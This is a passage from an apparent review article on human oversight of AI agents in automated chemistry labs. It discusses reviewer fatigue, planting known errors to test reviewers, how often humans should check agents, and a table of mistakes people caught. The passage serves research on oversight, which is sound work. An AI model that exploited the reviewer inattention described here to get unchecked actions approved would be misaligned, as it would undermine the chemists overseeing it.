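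Scientists do not seem to trust AI blindly. A survey by the publisher Wiley, cited in the article, found that the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about invented output rose from 51% to 64%. But a worried reviewer can still start approving requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones.

No published study of a chemistry agent appears to have measured how a reviewer's attention changes over a long series of approvals. The nearest evidence is that the automation expert overlooked several errors in AutoLabs' procedures, but that was one person, and tiredness may not have contributed.

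The way an agent presents its work could also lead people to trust it too much. In Toronto, the objective on the approval card was the agent's paraphrase of the researcher's message. A reviewer who remembers the original request may assume the paraphrase matches it. Comparing the two texts side by side would take only a moment.

A laboratory could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known ones among the requests, provided that software blocks those requests from running. Five would be too few, because a reviewer who misses 45% of similar mistakes still has about a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵). Catching 30 out of 30 would suggest a miss rate of no more than about 10%.

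Training might help too. The 2023 article *Driving school for self-driving labs* points out that researchers rarely receive any for this kind of work. It describes the operator's job in terms of knobs, which are the settings a person can change, and gauges, which are the information that shows whether to change them.

### How much people should be involved

The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) summarises an argument about catalysis research by Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter in *Nature Catalysis*. They argue that AI can find the best experiments within a given framework but cannot yet question that framework or redefine the scientific question, so people should keep a controlling role in the loop.

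La Agente Óptima is a more recent, partial counterexample. When it could not reach its target, it recommended different ingredients, which would change part of the framework, but it did not reassess whether the target was worth pursuing.

Scheurer and Reuter also want AI that responds reliably when people change the loop. The Toronto budget change is a small example of why this matters. The system had no proper way to accept a reasonable request made 20 minutes after approval.

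Cissé and colleagues worry more about delay. They warn that waiting for a person could become the slowest step in robotic laboratories that run around the clock, particularly for fast experiments in small batches. They still want people involved, and suggest combining language models with researchers' knowledge where the work needs decisions more often than people can make them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern experiments of different lengths. A half-hour wait triples the time for a 15-minute measurement but adds only 0.3% to a week-long test. Scheurer and Reuter work on catalysts, where researchers have to test how a material degrades over long periods, and they identify this testing as the slowest step. A laboratory in that field has time for a chemist to consider every round, while fast screening needs limits approved in advance.

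Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Varinia Bernales, the senior scientists on the Toronto paper, put more weight on the system around the agent. The Toronto paper cites their 2026 commentary in *Chem*, "Building trust infrastructure for agentic experimental science beyond fragile eloquence", among works that emphasise safety, human oversight and records of each action. It concludes that a laboratory should define where an agent may act instead of giving it unrestricted control of hardware. The principle is sound, but the Toronto campaign tested it mostly on duplicates and busy instruments.

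*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that in science as a whole, agents can produce more results than people can check and, unlike human scientists, can't be questioned or sanctioned. It therefore calls for workflows that outsiders can observe by default, checking methods that scale, and clear attribution. Observable records would help a chemist decide which results to check, but the chemist would still need time to check them.

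Even forecasts of highly autonomous laboratories include work for people. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a future in which agents run the entire loop of catalyst discovery while scientists edit the model's assumptions, interpret patterns and steer the campaign. In *Autonomous chemistry and materials innovation driven by scientific agents*, Xie, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2026) also leave framing the question, interpretation and oversight to scientists. They warn against equating a laboratory run by agents with autonomous discovery.

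There is fairly broad agreement that people should set the goal and judge what the results mean. It is harder to determine how often they need to check the work in between, and there is little direct evidence on this.

### Comparing work with and without a check

A direct test of human checks would run the same campaign many times, with checks in half of the runs. The two runs in Liverpool come closest to this. In the unmonitored run, the model lost track of its best mixture. The log of the monitored run, in which people restarted failed analyses, shows no such lapse. This suggests that the restarts prevented some mistakes, but the monitored run still ended with a less active mixture than the unmonitored one. The two runs also had different instructions and each was done only once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of monitoring.

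Other studies have tested human input, which is not quite the same as a check. In simulated campaigns, Cissé and colleagues found that adding people's hypotheses could help the search. In simulations based on real materials data, including people in a Bayesian optimisation loop also made it less likely to settle on a false best result. In the AutoLabs test, an expert usually helped but non-experts sometimes did harm, so a checkpoint's value depends on the expertise of the person involved.

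Cost is probably the main reason for the lack of controlled tests. If a checkpoint cut the share of campaigns spoiled by a serious mistake from 40% to 20%, a study would need about 80 campaigns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few laboratories could run 160 physical campaigns for such a test.

Simulated campaigns would be much cheaper. Toronto's simulated instrument can repeat a campaign with real data, and Liverpool's software can copy a campaign at any batch and run the copies separately from there. Researchers could plant the same mistake in each copy and give only some of the copies to a reviewer. This test would not capture what a person notices at the bench, but it could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes in the records.

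Most of the evidence so far consists of individual cases in which someone caught a mistake. Published accounts probably favour successful checks, because researchers cannot report a mistake that everyone missed.

| Project | What people caught | When | What weakens or complicates the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Maria | A solvent that might react with some oxidants | Before the run | Nobody ran the uncorrected plan |
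| AutoLabs | Errors in written procedures | Before any run | The same expert missed others |
| VERID | Pipette tips too low in the wells | After a test gave poor results | The agent had already detected the discrepancy |
| La Agente Óptima | A lamp that had shifted | During the campaign | Two false values had reached the optimiser, and nobody told the agent |
| Liverpool, first phase | A saturated detector | The team changed the method after 320 experiments | The first split peak was in sample 142 |
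| Liverpool, monitored run | Failed analyses in four batches | During the campaign | The final mixture was the weakest of the three retested |
| Human and model recipes | Unexpected crystals worth examining | After the run | Neither plan had predicted them |
| ChemCrow comparison | Factual errors in GPT-4's answers | After the work | The chemists were scoring the answers, not supervising a project |
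| A-Lab | Doubtful identifications of new materials | After publication | The formal correction came in 2026, for a 2023 paper |
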